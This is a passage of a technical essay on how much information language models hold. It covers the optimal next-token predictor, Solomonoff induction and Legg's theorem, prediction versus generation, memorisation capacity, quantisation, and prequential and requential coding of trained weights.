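### What this implies for chess and text

AlphaZero fits the same pattern. With unlimited computation, a short program could play perfect chess using minimax, which follows every possible line of play to the end and assumes that both sides choose their best moves. But the time minimax needs grows exponentially with the size of the board, and no computer could finish the calculation for chess. AlphaZero's network plays well without this calculation by storing knowledge about positions in tens of millions of weights.

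The measured complexity of that knowledge depends on whether the time limit is long enough to repeat AlphaZero's training. If it is, a model can consist of the rules and the training code, which recreate the network when the program runs. If the limit allows only enough time to choose moves, the model has to include the weights or something that does the same job. So the answer to the puzzle is that training produced structure that takes a lot of computation to recreate, even though a short program can specify it.

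The same reasoning weakens one argument that language models are simple. If all text ultimately comes from a universe with short physical laws and simple starting conditions, a short program that simulated the universe might describe the text. Finzi and colleagues point out that this simulation would need far more computation than any physical observer could have. A model that has to predict text with real computers would still need a long description of words, people and events.

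A dataset's epiplexity changes with the time limit. The published values are also estimates, which researchers obtain by measuring how much information neural networks take in during training. A better architecture or training method could yield a shorter description, as the looped model did.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. Assuming that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data. For a trillion bits of data, the base-2 logarithm is only about 40. The proof also doesn't identify a particular source with this property.

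They suspect the much stronger claim that the best model can be arbitrarily longer than the program that generated the data, even if the model is allowed more time than that program. Their experiments on rule 54, and others in which the network has to infer hidden parts of the input, support this, but nobody has proved it.

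## What accurate next-token prediction requires

Finzi and colleagues tested three cellular-automaton rules using the same training objective, and the amount there was for a network to learn differed greatly between them. The loss formula scores predictions regardless of how they are produced, so what a model has to do to achieve a low loss depends on the text.

### The predictions with the lowest loss

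Suppose that in some source of text, "The capital of Denmark is" continues with "Copenhagen" 80% of the time and with "located" 20% of the time. A model that gives "Copenhagen" a probability of q and "located" the rest has an expected loss of

−0.8 log₂ q − 0.2 log₂(1 − q)

| Probability given to "Copenhagen" | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 bit |
| 0.8 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.95 | 0.92 bits |

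The loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the true one, and overconfidence costs nearly as much as ignorance. The same holds for any number of tokens. If p is the true distribution and q is the model's, then

expected loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy of the source and D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) derives this formula for whole sequences. The model has no influence over H(p), so it can only lower D(p‖q), which is never negative. To see why, note that ln z is never more than z − 1, so

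−D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0

with equality only when q equals p. The true conditional distribution of the text is therefore the unique optimum, at least for contexts that can actually occur.

How complicated that optimum is depends on the source. For fair coin flips, the best prediction is always 50% heads and 50% tails. For a mixed collection, the best prediction also has to account for where the text came from. In the earlier example, an answer directly followed a question 90% of the time on quiz pages and 10% of the time in essays. If the preceding text makes a quiz page nine times as likely as an essay, the best probability for an answer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

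The optimal predictor is about as complex as the source of the text, if complexity means the length of the shortest program. Drawing tokens from the predictor one at a time produces text with the same statistics as the source, so a program for the predictor is nearly a program for the source. A program that generates the text can also be turned into a predictor by running it with every possible set of random choices and counting the results, though this can take an astronomical amount of time. For web text, the source includes chess players, weather, markets and everyone who writes online.

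A model reaches the lowest possible loss on a fixed training text by memorising it. Nearly every long context in a large collection occurs only once, so the model does best by giving a probability of 1 to the token that followed. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024) show in *Next-token prediction capacity* that a network needs about n × V weights to guarantee the lowest loss on any text with n distinct contexts and a vocabulary of V tokens. About that many are enough for a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network that GPT models use.

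If Open-1B has a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, its 1.61 billion weights can guarantee a perfect fit for at most about 32,000 contexts. Its training text had hundreds of billions of contexts, so to get a low loss, it has to rely on regularities that many of them share.

### A table of letter pairs

The simplest predictor that uses context is a bigram table, which has a row of next-token probabilities for each possible previous token. Madden and colleagues recount that the mathematician Andrey Markov computed probabilities of this kind in 1913 for the vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*.

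The same loss formula trains such a table. If "n" is followed by "a" 600 times and by "e" 400 times, the loss for that row is lowest at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so counting gives the best table directly. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) builds a table this way and uses it to track how closely a transformer's predictions resemble pair counts at each stage of training.

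Karpathy counted the letter pairs in microgpt's file of names in an earlier video lecture, and his table had an average loss of about 2.45 nats. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the equivalent figure for English prose in 1951, using 26 letters and a space. Open-1B's loss of 3.75 bits per token is comparable if its tokens average four characters:

| Predictor | Adjustable numbers | Text | Loss per character |
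|---|---|---|---|
| Table of letter pairs | 729 | First names | 3.54 bits |
| Microgpt | 4,192 | First names | 3.42 bits |
| Table of letter pairs | 729 | English prose | 3.32 bits |
| Open-1B | 1.61 billion | Web pages, code and mathematics | About 0.94 bits |

On names, microgpt predicts only slightly better than a table with about a sixth as many numbers. On longer text, a large model predicts much better than a table, but this comparison is rough because the last two rows use different texts and alphabets.

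A larger predictor can also be worse. For example, a bigram table for GPT-2's vocabulary would be larger than GPT-2 but less accurate. The objective ranks these predictors by loss but doesn't determine their size or complexity.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

The value of the loss does not fully determine the function a model learns. The loss depends only on contexts that occur in the text, so two models can make the same predictions in those contexts and different predictions everywhere else.

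Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Position* with a transformer trained on strings made of a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, such as "aabb" or "aaabbb". These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no "a" comes after a "b". The team then gave the model openings that already broke the second rule, such as "abaa". The model could still obey the first rule by adding "bb".

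Such openings never occur in the language, so how the model completes them doesn't affect the loss. The trained transformer still completed 43.7% of them with matching numbers, averaged over 20 training runs, compared with none before training. The team then trained two more models with an extra loss term, which rewarded one model for following the first rule on these openings and penalised the other for doing so. All three models reached the same minimal test loss on the original language, but their success rates on the broken openings were very different.

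The second and third models had extra training that developers wouldn't normally use, so the experiment doesn't measure how much ordinary models vary. But nobody could have told the three models apart by their test loss. The 43.7% must come from other features of the transformer and its training, which researchers call inductive biases.

Web text contains far more kinds of context than this language, but a similar problem arises for contexts that are merely rare. Suppose a type of prompt has a probability of one in a trillion, and the correct model gives its two most likely continuations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. Swapping those two probabilities makes the model's top answer wrong on every such prompt, but raises its expected loss by only 0.3 trillionths of a bit.

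In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Reizinger and colleagues used a swap of this kind to prove that, for a particular type of text source, a model with this ability and a model without it can have arbitrarily close losses. A prompt with many examples is very improbable, so it has only a tiny effect on the average loss.

### Solomonoff induction

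At the other extreme from a bigram table is a predictor that works on every computable sequence. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, defined it in the 1960s. It gives each string x a weight

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p| over all programs p whose output begins with x

where |p| is the length of p in bits. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). In other words, it considers every program that could have produced the data so far, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

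If the shortest program for a sequence has K bits, that program alone contributes 2^−K to the sum, so M(x) is at least 2^−K however long x gets. The losses on successive bits add up to at most −log₂ M(x), so the total loss over the infinite sequence is at most K bits. For the digits of π, with a program of perhaps 3,000 bits, the predictor would lose at most 3,000 bits in total, and its predictions would eventually become and stay almost perfect.

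The definition fits on one line, but nobody can compute M(x), because that would require knowing which programs run forever without ever producing x.

### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg concluded in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no computable prediction method can be both short and nearly as general as Solomonoff induction.

In his setting, a predictor is a program that reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. It "learns" a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right. The predictor has unlimited running time and data. K is the length of the shortest program, as before.

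The proof works by building a sequence that always contradicts the predictor. For example, take a predictor that guesses 0 at first and afterwards repeats the last bit it saw. The contrary sequence starts with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0, and the result is 101010…, a very simple sequence that this predictor always gets wrong. The general argument has four steps:

1. Let p be a predictor that learns every sequence with a K of at most n.
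2. Build a sequence ω by running p on the bits so far and adding the opposite of its guess. Since p is wrong every time, it doesn't learn ω, so K(ω) must be greater than n.
3. A program for ω needs only p and a few fixed instructions to run it and flip its guesses, so K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c for some constant c.
4. Therefore K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that can learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n. Using probabilities instead of firm guesses doesn't help, because a sequence can still be built from whichever bit the predictor rates less likely at each step, and on that sequence the predictor does no better than a coin flip.

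The bound is nearly exact. Legg describes a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits, plus a constant, that learns all these sequences. It stores the number of programs of up to n bits that keep producing output forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have produced enough output to predict the next symbol, then uses the prediction of one whose output matches the data so far. For n = 1,000, the predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus the constant.

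The theorem is about predictors that learn every sequence up to a certain complexity. A predictor can still learn some individual sequences that are far more complex than itself. Legg's example is a random string of any length followed by zeros forever. A program that always predicts 0 gets every bit right once the zeros begin, even if the random part is a billion bits long. One fixed predictor can also learn any sequence that repeats a string forever, since it can copy the string from the data.

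### What the theorem implies for scripts and models

A version of microgpt that retrains from scratch after every new token and then predicts the next one would be a script of about 9 kilobytes, or 72,000 bits. A slightly longer Python program could generate a sequence that this version always predicts badly, by running the script at each step and outputting the token with the lowest predicted probability. The lowest of 27 probabilities is at most 1/27, so the loss would never fall below 4.75 bits per token. The same method works against any short training script, so none can accurately predict every sequence that a short program can generate.

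But the zeros and the repeating strings show that a short program can learn something much more complex than itself if the data supply the missing information. So the length of a training script doesn't limit the complexity of the text it can learn to predict.

We can't use Legg's theorem to show that a trained model with fixed weights must be complex because it predicts well. The model would have to learn every sequence up to some large complexity n, and no ordinary language model comes close. For example, a program of a few dozen characters can print a sequence that is 1 at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 everywhere else. If a model's context is limited to the last million tokens, it will eventually contain only zeros before each 1, exactly as it does before most of the zeros. The model's input is then the same in both cases, so it makes mistakes forever. Legg's theorem therefore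 gives a lower limit of at most a few hundred bits on the complexity of a model whose weights fill gigabytes.

The theorem also has little bearing on natural text, because its proof uses a sequence that nobody would write. Legg also describes a single short predictor that learns any sequence whose first k bits some program can produce in fewer than 2ᵏ steps, once k is large enough. After seeing k bits, the predictor runs every program of up to k bits for 2ᵏ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one whose output matches those bits to predict the next. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore too slow to compute in practice.

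If real text comes from processes that run at an ordinary speed, a short predictor is enough in principle. But its search could take up to about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to predict just the 101st bit. A practical predictor has to replace that search with something it has already learned, and Legg's theorem doesn't establish how long the learned part must be.

### Predicting compared with producing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, has argued that a model may need to be more capable than the people whose writing it predicts. His example is a list on the internet where each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. One line might be "8633, 89, 97". A person can write that line by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a model has to factor 8633 to predict "89".

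*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* shows that a perfect predictor has the same total loss in either direction, and the list makes this easy to check. Suppose the writer picks each prime at random from the 21 primes with two digits:

| Order on the line | First number | Second number | Third number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89, 97, 8633 | 4.39 bits | 4.39 bits | 0 | 8.78 bits |
| 8633, 89, 97 | 7.78 bits | 1 bit | 0 | 8.78 bits |

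Predicting the product of two primes from the primes requires multiplication, while predicting the primes from their product requires factoring. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) gives a similar explanation for single-digit multiplications such as 3 × 4 = 12. Both tasks are easy with two-digit primes. With 300-digit primes, a computer can still multiply almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product in a practical time. A predictor that can't factor would have a loss of nearly 1,000 bits on the first prime, compared with 1 bit for a perfect predictor.

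Finzi and colleagues found a gap of this kind in a trained network. They used pairs of rows from rule 30, with one row eight steps after the other. The network's loss reached the theoretical minimum when it predicted the later row from the earlier one, but stayed above the minimum when it predicted the earlier row from the later one.

In a 2019 talk, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the more familiar example of a murder mystery that names the criminal near the end. A model that can predict the name must have worked it out from the clues. Finzi and colleagues point out that the mystery's writer may never have solved it, since a writer can choose the murderer first and then write clues to fit.

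### Tests with hidden information

Finzi and colleagues studied the detective's task in a controlled setting by generating data from a complete starting point and then hiding part of it from the network.

The first test used a random row of 32 cells and ran rule 30 for four steps, which was few enough for the network to learn. The network received the starting row without its first h cells, with h between 0 and 5, and had to predict the row after the four steps, one cell at a time.

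For example, two hidden cells allow four possible starting rows. If three of them lead to a result that begins with 0, the best probability to assign to 0 is 75%. If the first cell turns out to be 1, only one candidate remains, and it determines the rest of the result. When the four results all differ, the losses add up to log₂ 4, or 2 bits, whichever row is correct.

The networks' losses converged to h bits, but the compute needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h. That fits trying all 2ʰ candidates and eliminating those that don't match. Generating a result takes 128 table lookups, while checking all 32 candidates for five hidden cells takes 4,096. Estimated epiplexity, the length of the best model under a compute limit, also rose as the team hid more cells. The team inferred the strategy from the losses and the compute, so a network might have used another method that needs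 similar compute.

The second test used Markov chains, which are sequences generated from a bigram table. For each sequence, the team drew a new random table for eight symbols and sampled 512 symbols from it. The network's input was the table with h of its rows missing, followed by the sequence.

The network only has to look up the probabilities for a visible row, but it has to estimate those for a missing row from the sequence so far. For example, if C has appeared eight times and A followed it six times, A is likely to follow the next C. The program that generated the data never makes such an estimate because it has the full table.

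When some rows were missing and others were visible, the networks learned to use the visible rows first and to estimate the missing ones later. Their final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that does both. Epiplexity was higher in these cases than when the table was entirely visible or entirely missing, as one would expect if the network had to learn two methods instead of one. The extra method takes little compute here, so predicting data can require a longer program than producing it even when prediction doesn't require exponentially more compute.

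A third experiment used chess games from the website Lichess. One group of models was given the moves first and then the final position, which can be computed from the moves by a simple procedure. Another group was given the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The second order gave a higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the two groups did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the position-first models, despite their higher loss in the original training, were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

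### How close real models come

One objection is that these arguments describe what a perfect predictor would need, and real models are far from perfect. A model that can't factor a number spreads its probability over many possible answers, so we can infer little about a model from the difficulty of a task it fails at.

The objection is right about the extreme cases because the loss is averaged over all tokens. If one line of 300-digit primes appears in every trillion tokens, learning to factor would lower the average loss by about a billionth of a bit per token. In a detective novel of 100,000 tokens with ten equally likely suspects, identifying the murderer lowers the total loss by 3.3 bits, or 0.000033 bits per token. The reduction is larger if the same skill helps predict other tokens, and keeping track of who knows what probably helps on many pages of a novel.

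Nobody knows the entropy of text, so it is hard to measure how far real models are from the optimum. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) fits a formula to the losses of several hundred models and extrapolates it to unlimited weights and data. By that formula, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss about 0.36 bits per token above the extrapolated limit, or about 360 bits over a page of 1,000 tokens. The true entropy could be lower than this limit, because the limit applies only to networks and training methods like those in the paper.

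A better argument for complexity starts from the loss a model has reached. Each class of simple predictors has a minimum loss, so a model that gets below it on new text must be doing something that the class can't. For the English that Shannon studied, no predictor that uses only the previous letter can get below 3.32 bits per letter. He estimated that one using only word frequencies can't get below about 2.14.

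Open-1B's figure of about 0.94 bits is far below both. Differences between the texts probably account for some of the gap, since code is more repetitive than prose. Memorisation can account for very little, because the weights can store at most 0.064 bits per training token. Open-1B must therefore be using much more of the context than the previous letter or the frequency of words, which we could not have learned from the loss formula alone.

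## How many bits of information trained weights hold

The size of a trained model's weight file, plus the short program that runs it, is an upper limit on the model's description length. For a model with a billion weights at 16 bits each, the limit is about 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. A large file shows that the model is complex only if most of those bits matter. Researchers have tested whether they do by looking for shorter descriptions that predict about as well, and by measuring how much information a network can store.

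### Rounding and removing weights

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. Urdshals and colleagues used a simple version in which the values are evenly spaced between −m and m, and any weight outside that range moves to the nearest end. With m = 0.6 and seven values (−0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6), a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4 and a weight of 0.95 becomes 0.6. Three bits are enough to record which of the seven values a weight has.

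Better methods take into account how sensitive the loss is to each weight. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) write in *Requential Coding* that the best methods need 4 bits or fewer per weight, with only a minor loss in performance. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) mention models in *How much do language models memorize?* that keep much of their usefulness at fewer than 2 bits per weight. DeepSeek stores most of V4-Pro's weights in 4 bits. At 4 bits per weight, the billion-weight model takes up 500 megabytes, so about three quarters of its original file made little difference to its predictions.

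Pruning removes the weights that contribute least by setting them to zero. Qiu and colleagues cite studies in which only a small fraction of the weights was necessary. Pruning saves less space than that fraction suggests, because a description of the pruned model also has to record which weights remain. If 10% of a billion weights survive at 16 bits each, their values take 200 megabytes and their positions take about 59 megabytes more.

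Adapting a trained model to a new task can take far less information. Urdshals and colleagues describe a 2021 result on RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights. Adjusting 200 numbers was enough to reach 90% of the performance achieved by adjusting all the weights. But those 200 numbers represent only a change to the model, and it is unclear how that count relates to the complexity of the original weights.

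A quantisation method that uses at least one bit per weight can't compress a billion weights below 125 megabytes, however little the model has learned. Suppose someone starts a billion-weight network from a random seed and trains it on a few sentences. The seed, the sentences and the training code describe the trained weights in a few kilobytes. But Qiu and colleagues point out that the final weights of such a model typically have no simple pattern that pruning or rounding could use.

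### Room for error around the weights

Rounding works when many nearby settings of the weights give almost the same loss. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how large this set of nearby settings is.

If a network has two weights, a and b, and its loss exceeds the minimum by a² + b², then the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a disc of area πε. If the excess were just a², whatever the value of b, those settings would fill a strip of width 2√ε. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by a factor of only 10. Specifying a setting inside the region then takes 6.6 more bits for the disc and 3.3 more for the strip.

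In general, the volume of good settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, so λ is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. When every weight affects the loss separately, λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks have a smaller λ because many combinations of weights do the same thing.

Urdshals and colleagues prove that a two-part code exists whose length exceeds the ideal by about λ log n, where n is the number of data points. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the weights matches their source exactly. If a model had a billion weights that all mattered separately and was trained on 20 billion data points, λ log₂ n would be about 17 bits per weight, more than the 16 bits per weight stored in a 16-bit file. Any shorter description would have to exploit redundancy among the weights.

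They then compared λ with quantisation in Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. For models with up to 6.9 billion weights, they found the coarsest rounding of the weights that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They estimated λ separately, by moving the weights randomly near their trained values and measuring the average rise in loss. Over a large part of training, the relationship between the two measures was nearly linear, with an R² of 0.98, although the fits left out some of the saved copies.

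Copies from later in training had a higher λ and needed finer rounding. Training made the models more complex in this sense but didn't change the number of weights, so λ can't measure the number of weights.

The results are less useful for an exact bit count. A rise of 0.5 is large for a language model. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that their estimates of λ depend on the estimation settings and probably differ from the true values.

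### Filling a network with random tokens

Morris and colleagues measured how much a network can store by training GPT-style models on random tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can beat an even guess only by memorising. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token, and each sequence had 64 tokens, or 704 bits. The amount memorised was

704 × number of sequences − total loss on those sequences, in bits

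Small datasets fitted entirely into the weights. As the team added more sequences, the total number of bits memorised levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million weights in a 16-bit format had a capacity of 25.1 million bits, enough for about 35,700 sequences.

Across 16 model sizes, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per weight and ranged from about 2.9 to 3.9. The team's overall estimate is about 3.6. Switching to 32-bit numbers doubled the file size but raised the average only to 3.83 bits, so almost none of the extra precision was used to store information.

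The figure is a lower limit on what the weights could hold, because training may not find the best way to store the data. It also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies a similar method to random labels and finds 0.78 or 0.83 bits per weight, depending on how one fits the line. Allen-Zhu and Li, whom Morris and colleagues cite, earlier estimated about 2 bits.

The weights of these networks almost certainly have a Kolmogorov complexity close to 25 million bits or higher. With the weights and a short program, someone can write 25.1 million bits of random data in almost no additional space. If the weights could be described in only a million bits, that description would compress the random data by about 24 million bits, which is all but impossible by the counting argument for coin flips.

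A model can predict real text without memorising it, so Morris and colleagues measured memorisation by comparing each trained model with a stronger reference model that had seen much more text. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits about that passage.

As the amount of training text grew, the models memorised more until they were near capacity. After that, memorisation fell and their predictions on new text improved. With very small training sets, the models could reproduce the rest of any training passage from a 32-token prompt. With large ones, they completed training passages correctly about as often as passages they had never seen, which suggests that they were predicting the text rather than recalling it.

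The billion-weight model could memorise about 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. A model of this size is commonly trained on 20 billion tokens, because about 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a given training compute. At Open-1B's loss of 3.75 bits per token, that text contains 75 billion bits. Even if the model used its whole capacity for memorising, it could store less than 5% of the text.

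### Whether the weights count

A language model can compress text, and the better it predicts the text, the shorter the result. People disagree about whether the compressed size should include the weights.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) included the size of the weights in an adjusted compression score, and on small datasets the advantage of large models disappeared. The billion-weight model shows why. If each token represents four bytes of text and compresses to 3.75 bits, a gigabyte of text shrinks to 117 megabytes, but the weights add 2 gigabytes, so the total is more than twice the size of the original. A terabyte of text shrinks to 117 gigabytes, and the same 2 gigabytes of weights add little to the total.

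The Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a fixed sample of Wikipedia, counts the size of the decompression program as well as the compressed file. Any trained weights included in an entry therefore add to its total size. The contest also limits running time and memory.

Jack Rae, an AI researcher, has argued that the weights shouldn't count and that only the training code should. His argument relies on the prequential code, in which the sender and the receiver each train the same model as the data arrives. A very small model shows how it works. It predicts a string of A's and B's by counting the letters so far and adding one to each count, so after three A's it gives A a probability of 4/5. For the string AAABAAAA, the costs are:

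| Next letter | Probability the model gave it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1.00 bit |
| A | 2/3 | 0.58 bits |
| A | 3/4 | 0.42 bits |
| B | 1/5 | 2.32 bits |
| A | 4/6 | 0.58 bits |
| A | 5/7 | 0.49 bits |
| A | 6/8 | 0.42 bits |
| A | 7/9 | 0.36 bits |

The total is 6.17 bits. The receiver updates the same counts after decoding each letter, so both sides end with seven A's, one B and the same model without the sender ever transmitting the counts.

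The sender codes each batch of text using the language model's current weights, and then the sender and receiver both train on that batch. The length of the message is the length of the training code plus the sum of the losses on each batch before training on it. A network with 100 times as many weights doesn't make the message longer if it learns equally fast.

Rae is right that this is a complete description of the text and that the weights add nothing to its length. But to decode the message, the receiver has to repeat the whole training run, with arithmetic that matches the sender's exactly. For a billion weights and 20 billion tokens, that takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A computer that performs 10¹¹ operations per second would need about 38 years, so a contest with a strict time limit effectively excludes the method.

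The trained weights still contain information. The receiver can rebuild them only because the message contains all the text. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) credits Blier and Ollivier (2018) with observing that the description of the model is "contained" in the prequential code. Measuring the model's own complexity requires separating that description from the rest of the code.

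### Separating the model from the text

The obvious way to estimate how many bits the weights hold is to subtract one code length from another. In the letter example, the final model gives A a probability of 8/10. Someone who already had that model could code the string in 4.58 bits, compared with 6.17 for the prequential code. The extra 1.59 bits, which Yang and colleagues call the prequential regret, come from having to learn along the way.

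For a language model, the difference is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. This area is zero if the model learns nothing, because the curve is flat, and small if the model learns a simple pattern almost immediately. It is large only if the loss keeps falling for a long time.

Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 scaling formula gives a rough figure for the billion-weight model. The part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens D is about 411/D^0.28 nats. After 20 billion tokens it is 0.54 nats, and its average over the run is 0.74. The gap is 0.21 nats, or 0.30 bits, so

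0.30 × 20 × 10⁹ = 6 × 10⁹ bits

This is 6 bits per weight, or 750 megabytes. It is less than the 16-bit file but more than the 4-bit one.

Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why the subtraction isn't a proper measurement. First, the total code length and the code length for the text alone are both upper limits on the true lengths, and the difference between two upper limits needn't be an upper limit on anything. Second, even if a description of that length exists, it may not run in a reasonable time.

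Yang and colleagues prove that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper limit on the description length of its trained weights. The description uses a code that assigns fewer bits to weights that the training procedure is more likely to produce. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled photographs, the regret closely tracked the gap between performance on training images and on new ones, with correlations above 0.9.

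The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary pretrained language model such as Open-1B, which comes nowhere near a perfect fit.

### Sending only the teacher's choices

Requential coding, the method of Qiu and colleagues, describes a model without describing its training text. This works because a model can learn equally well from many different samples of the same kind of text. The description can therefore identify any sentences from which the model would learn the same things as it did from the originals.

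The method uses a student, which is the model to be described, and a teacher, usually a copy of the same network that trains on real text:

1. The sender and the receiver start with the same student and the same random seed.
2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches of text. The seed fixes the list, so both sides can produce any item on it.
3. The sender picks a candidate using a rule that makes the chosen batch statistically equivalent to one written by the teacher.
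4. The sender transmits the candidate's number.
5. Both sides train the student on that batch. The teacher trains on more real text, and the cycle repeats.

The receiver never needs the teacher or the real text.

For example, suppose that for one token the student gives "Copenhagen" and "located" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The sender accepts every "Copenhagen" candidate but only a quarter of the "located" candidates. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts about 500 "Copenhagen" and 125 "located", an 80/20 split that matches the teacher's probabilities.

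Sending a particular token with the student's probabilities would cost 1 bit. Selecting a token that merely follows the teacher's probabilities costs about

D(teacher‖student) = 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

where D is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that appears in the formula for expected loss. If the student and the teacher agree exactly, the first candidate always works and there is almost nothing to send. The message therefore grows only when the teacher has something to correct.

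A message can't be a fraction of a bit long, so each one has an overhead. Qiu and colleagues prove that the average length of a message is at most

D + 2 log₂(1 + D) + 5.21 bits

where D is now the divergence for the whole batch. They used batches of more than 100,000 tokens, for which the overhead is negligible.

### About one bit per weight

Qiu and colleagues compared the requential and prequential codes on networks with 100 million weights, trained on 2 billion tokens from three sources. They split OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, into characters; FineWeb, another web collection, into ordinary tokens; and CIFAR-5M, a set of small images, into pixels. The requential code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code. Its total stayed below 4 bits per weight on all three, while the prequential code was longer than a file that stores each weight in 32 bits.

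For language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the requential code came to roughly 1 bit per weight, and the figure fell as the models grew. At 1 bit per weight, the description of the billion-weight model takes 125 megabytes. The student and the teacher then differ by an average of 0.05 bits per token, while sending a token of real text takes 3.75 bits.

The description exists in principle, but nobody has written it out. Finding the right candidate takes about 2^D attempts, and D is about 26,000 for a batch of half a million tokens with a divergence of 0.05 bits per token, so the search is infeasible. Qiu and colleagues avoided it by drawing the student's training text directly from the teacher, which gives a sample from the same distribution, and adding up the divergences to get the length of the code. This takes about 2.3 times as much compute as ordinary training.

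Dividing the text into smaller blocks shortens the search but lengthens the code. A block of 400 tokens would have a D of about 20 bits, so the sender would need about a million candidates for each block. The overhead would add as many as 14 bits to each message, lengthening the whole description by as much as 70%, to about 210 megabytes. Sending the model this way would still take roughly 700,000 times as much computation as training it, according to Qiu and colleagues' formula for encoding time.

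Decoding takes much less computation than encoding, since the receiver only has to produce the chosen candidates and train on them. That still takes about as much computation as the original training run. Someone who has enough compute to run the model but not to train it can't use the description and still needs the weights, perhaps at 4 bits each.

Requential coding also describes the student, not the teacher. To describe an existing model such as Open-1B, someone would have to train a student to imitate it and accept any difference in performance. Quantisation also changes the model, because it rounds the weights, but it needs only the finished weights and not a new training run.

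Another limitation is that the code is probably longer than necessary, because its length can only grow during training. If the student learns something early and later forgets it, the code still includes the messages that taught it.

### Larger models with shorter descriptions

Requential coding can also compare networks of different sizes at the same loss. Qiu and colleagues trained models on FineWeb with up to a billion weights, and models on OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M with between 1.7 million and 247 million. For each dataset, they measured how long a code each larger model needed to match the final loss of the smallest model they plotted. Larger models needed shorter codes, and for large models the code was well below 1 bit per weight, the minimum for quantisation.

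This is because larger networks learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss after fewer corrections from the teacher and the sender has less to transmit. The same thing happened when the team averaged the predictions of two, four or eight networks with 77 million weights each. Larger groups had more weights in total but needed a shorter description to reach the loss of a single network.

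This is strong evidence against ranking models by complexity according to their number of weights. It is weaker evidence that larger models learn simpler functions, because decoding a larger model also takes more computation. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models might compress further with the help of a larger one, for example by using it to encode their training data. A fair comparison would have to allow the same amount of computation for decoding each model.

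### What a short description guarantees

A short description limits how much a model can overfit, that is, do worse on new text than on its training text. There are at most about 2^L models with a description of L bits. If L is small compared with the amount of training data, it is very unlikely that any of them fits the data well by luck.

Qiu and colleagues use a bound from earlier work by Finzi and others. With high probability, and after a slight smoothing of the model's predictions, the loss on new text exceeds the training loss by at most

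C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C, where C ≈ L ln 2 / D

Here L is the description length in bits, D is now the number of training tokens, V is the size of the vocabulary, and Σ depends on how much the loss varies. For the billion-weight model with 20 billion tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, leaving out the Σ term gives:

| Bits per weight | C | Guaranteed limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.555 | 7.1 nats |
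| 4 | 0.139 | 2.0 nats |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.6 nats |

Guessing evenly over that vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the guarantee from the 16-bit file is of little use. The guarantee from the 1-bit description is useful, though still loose. Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern in their measurements. Their largest OpenWebText model had 247 million weights and about 20 tokens per weight, and its guaranteed gap was 0.26 nats per character.

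The guarantee also improved with scale. C shrank because the measured codes grew more slowly than the number of weights. If the number of bits needed per weight had stayed constant, with 20 tokens per weight, C would not have fallen. Expecting this trend to continue for models far above a billion weights is an extrapolation.

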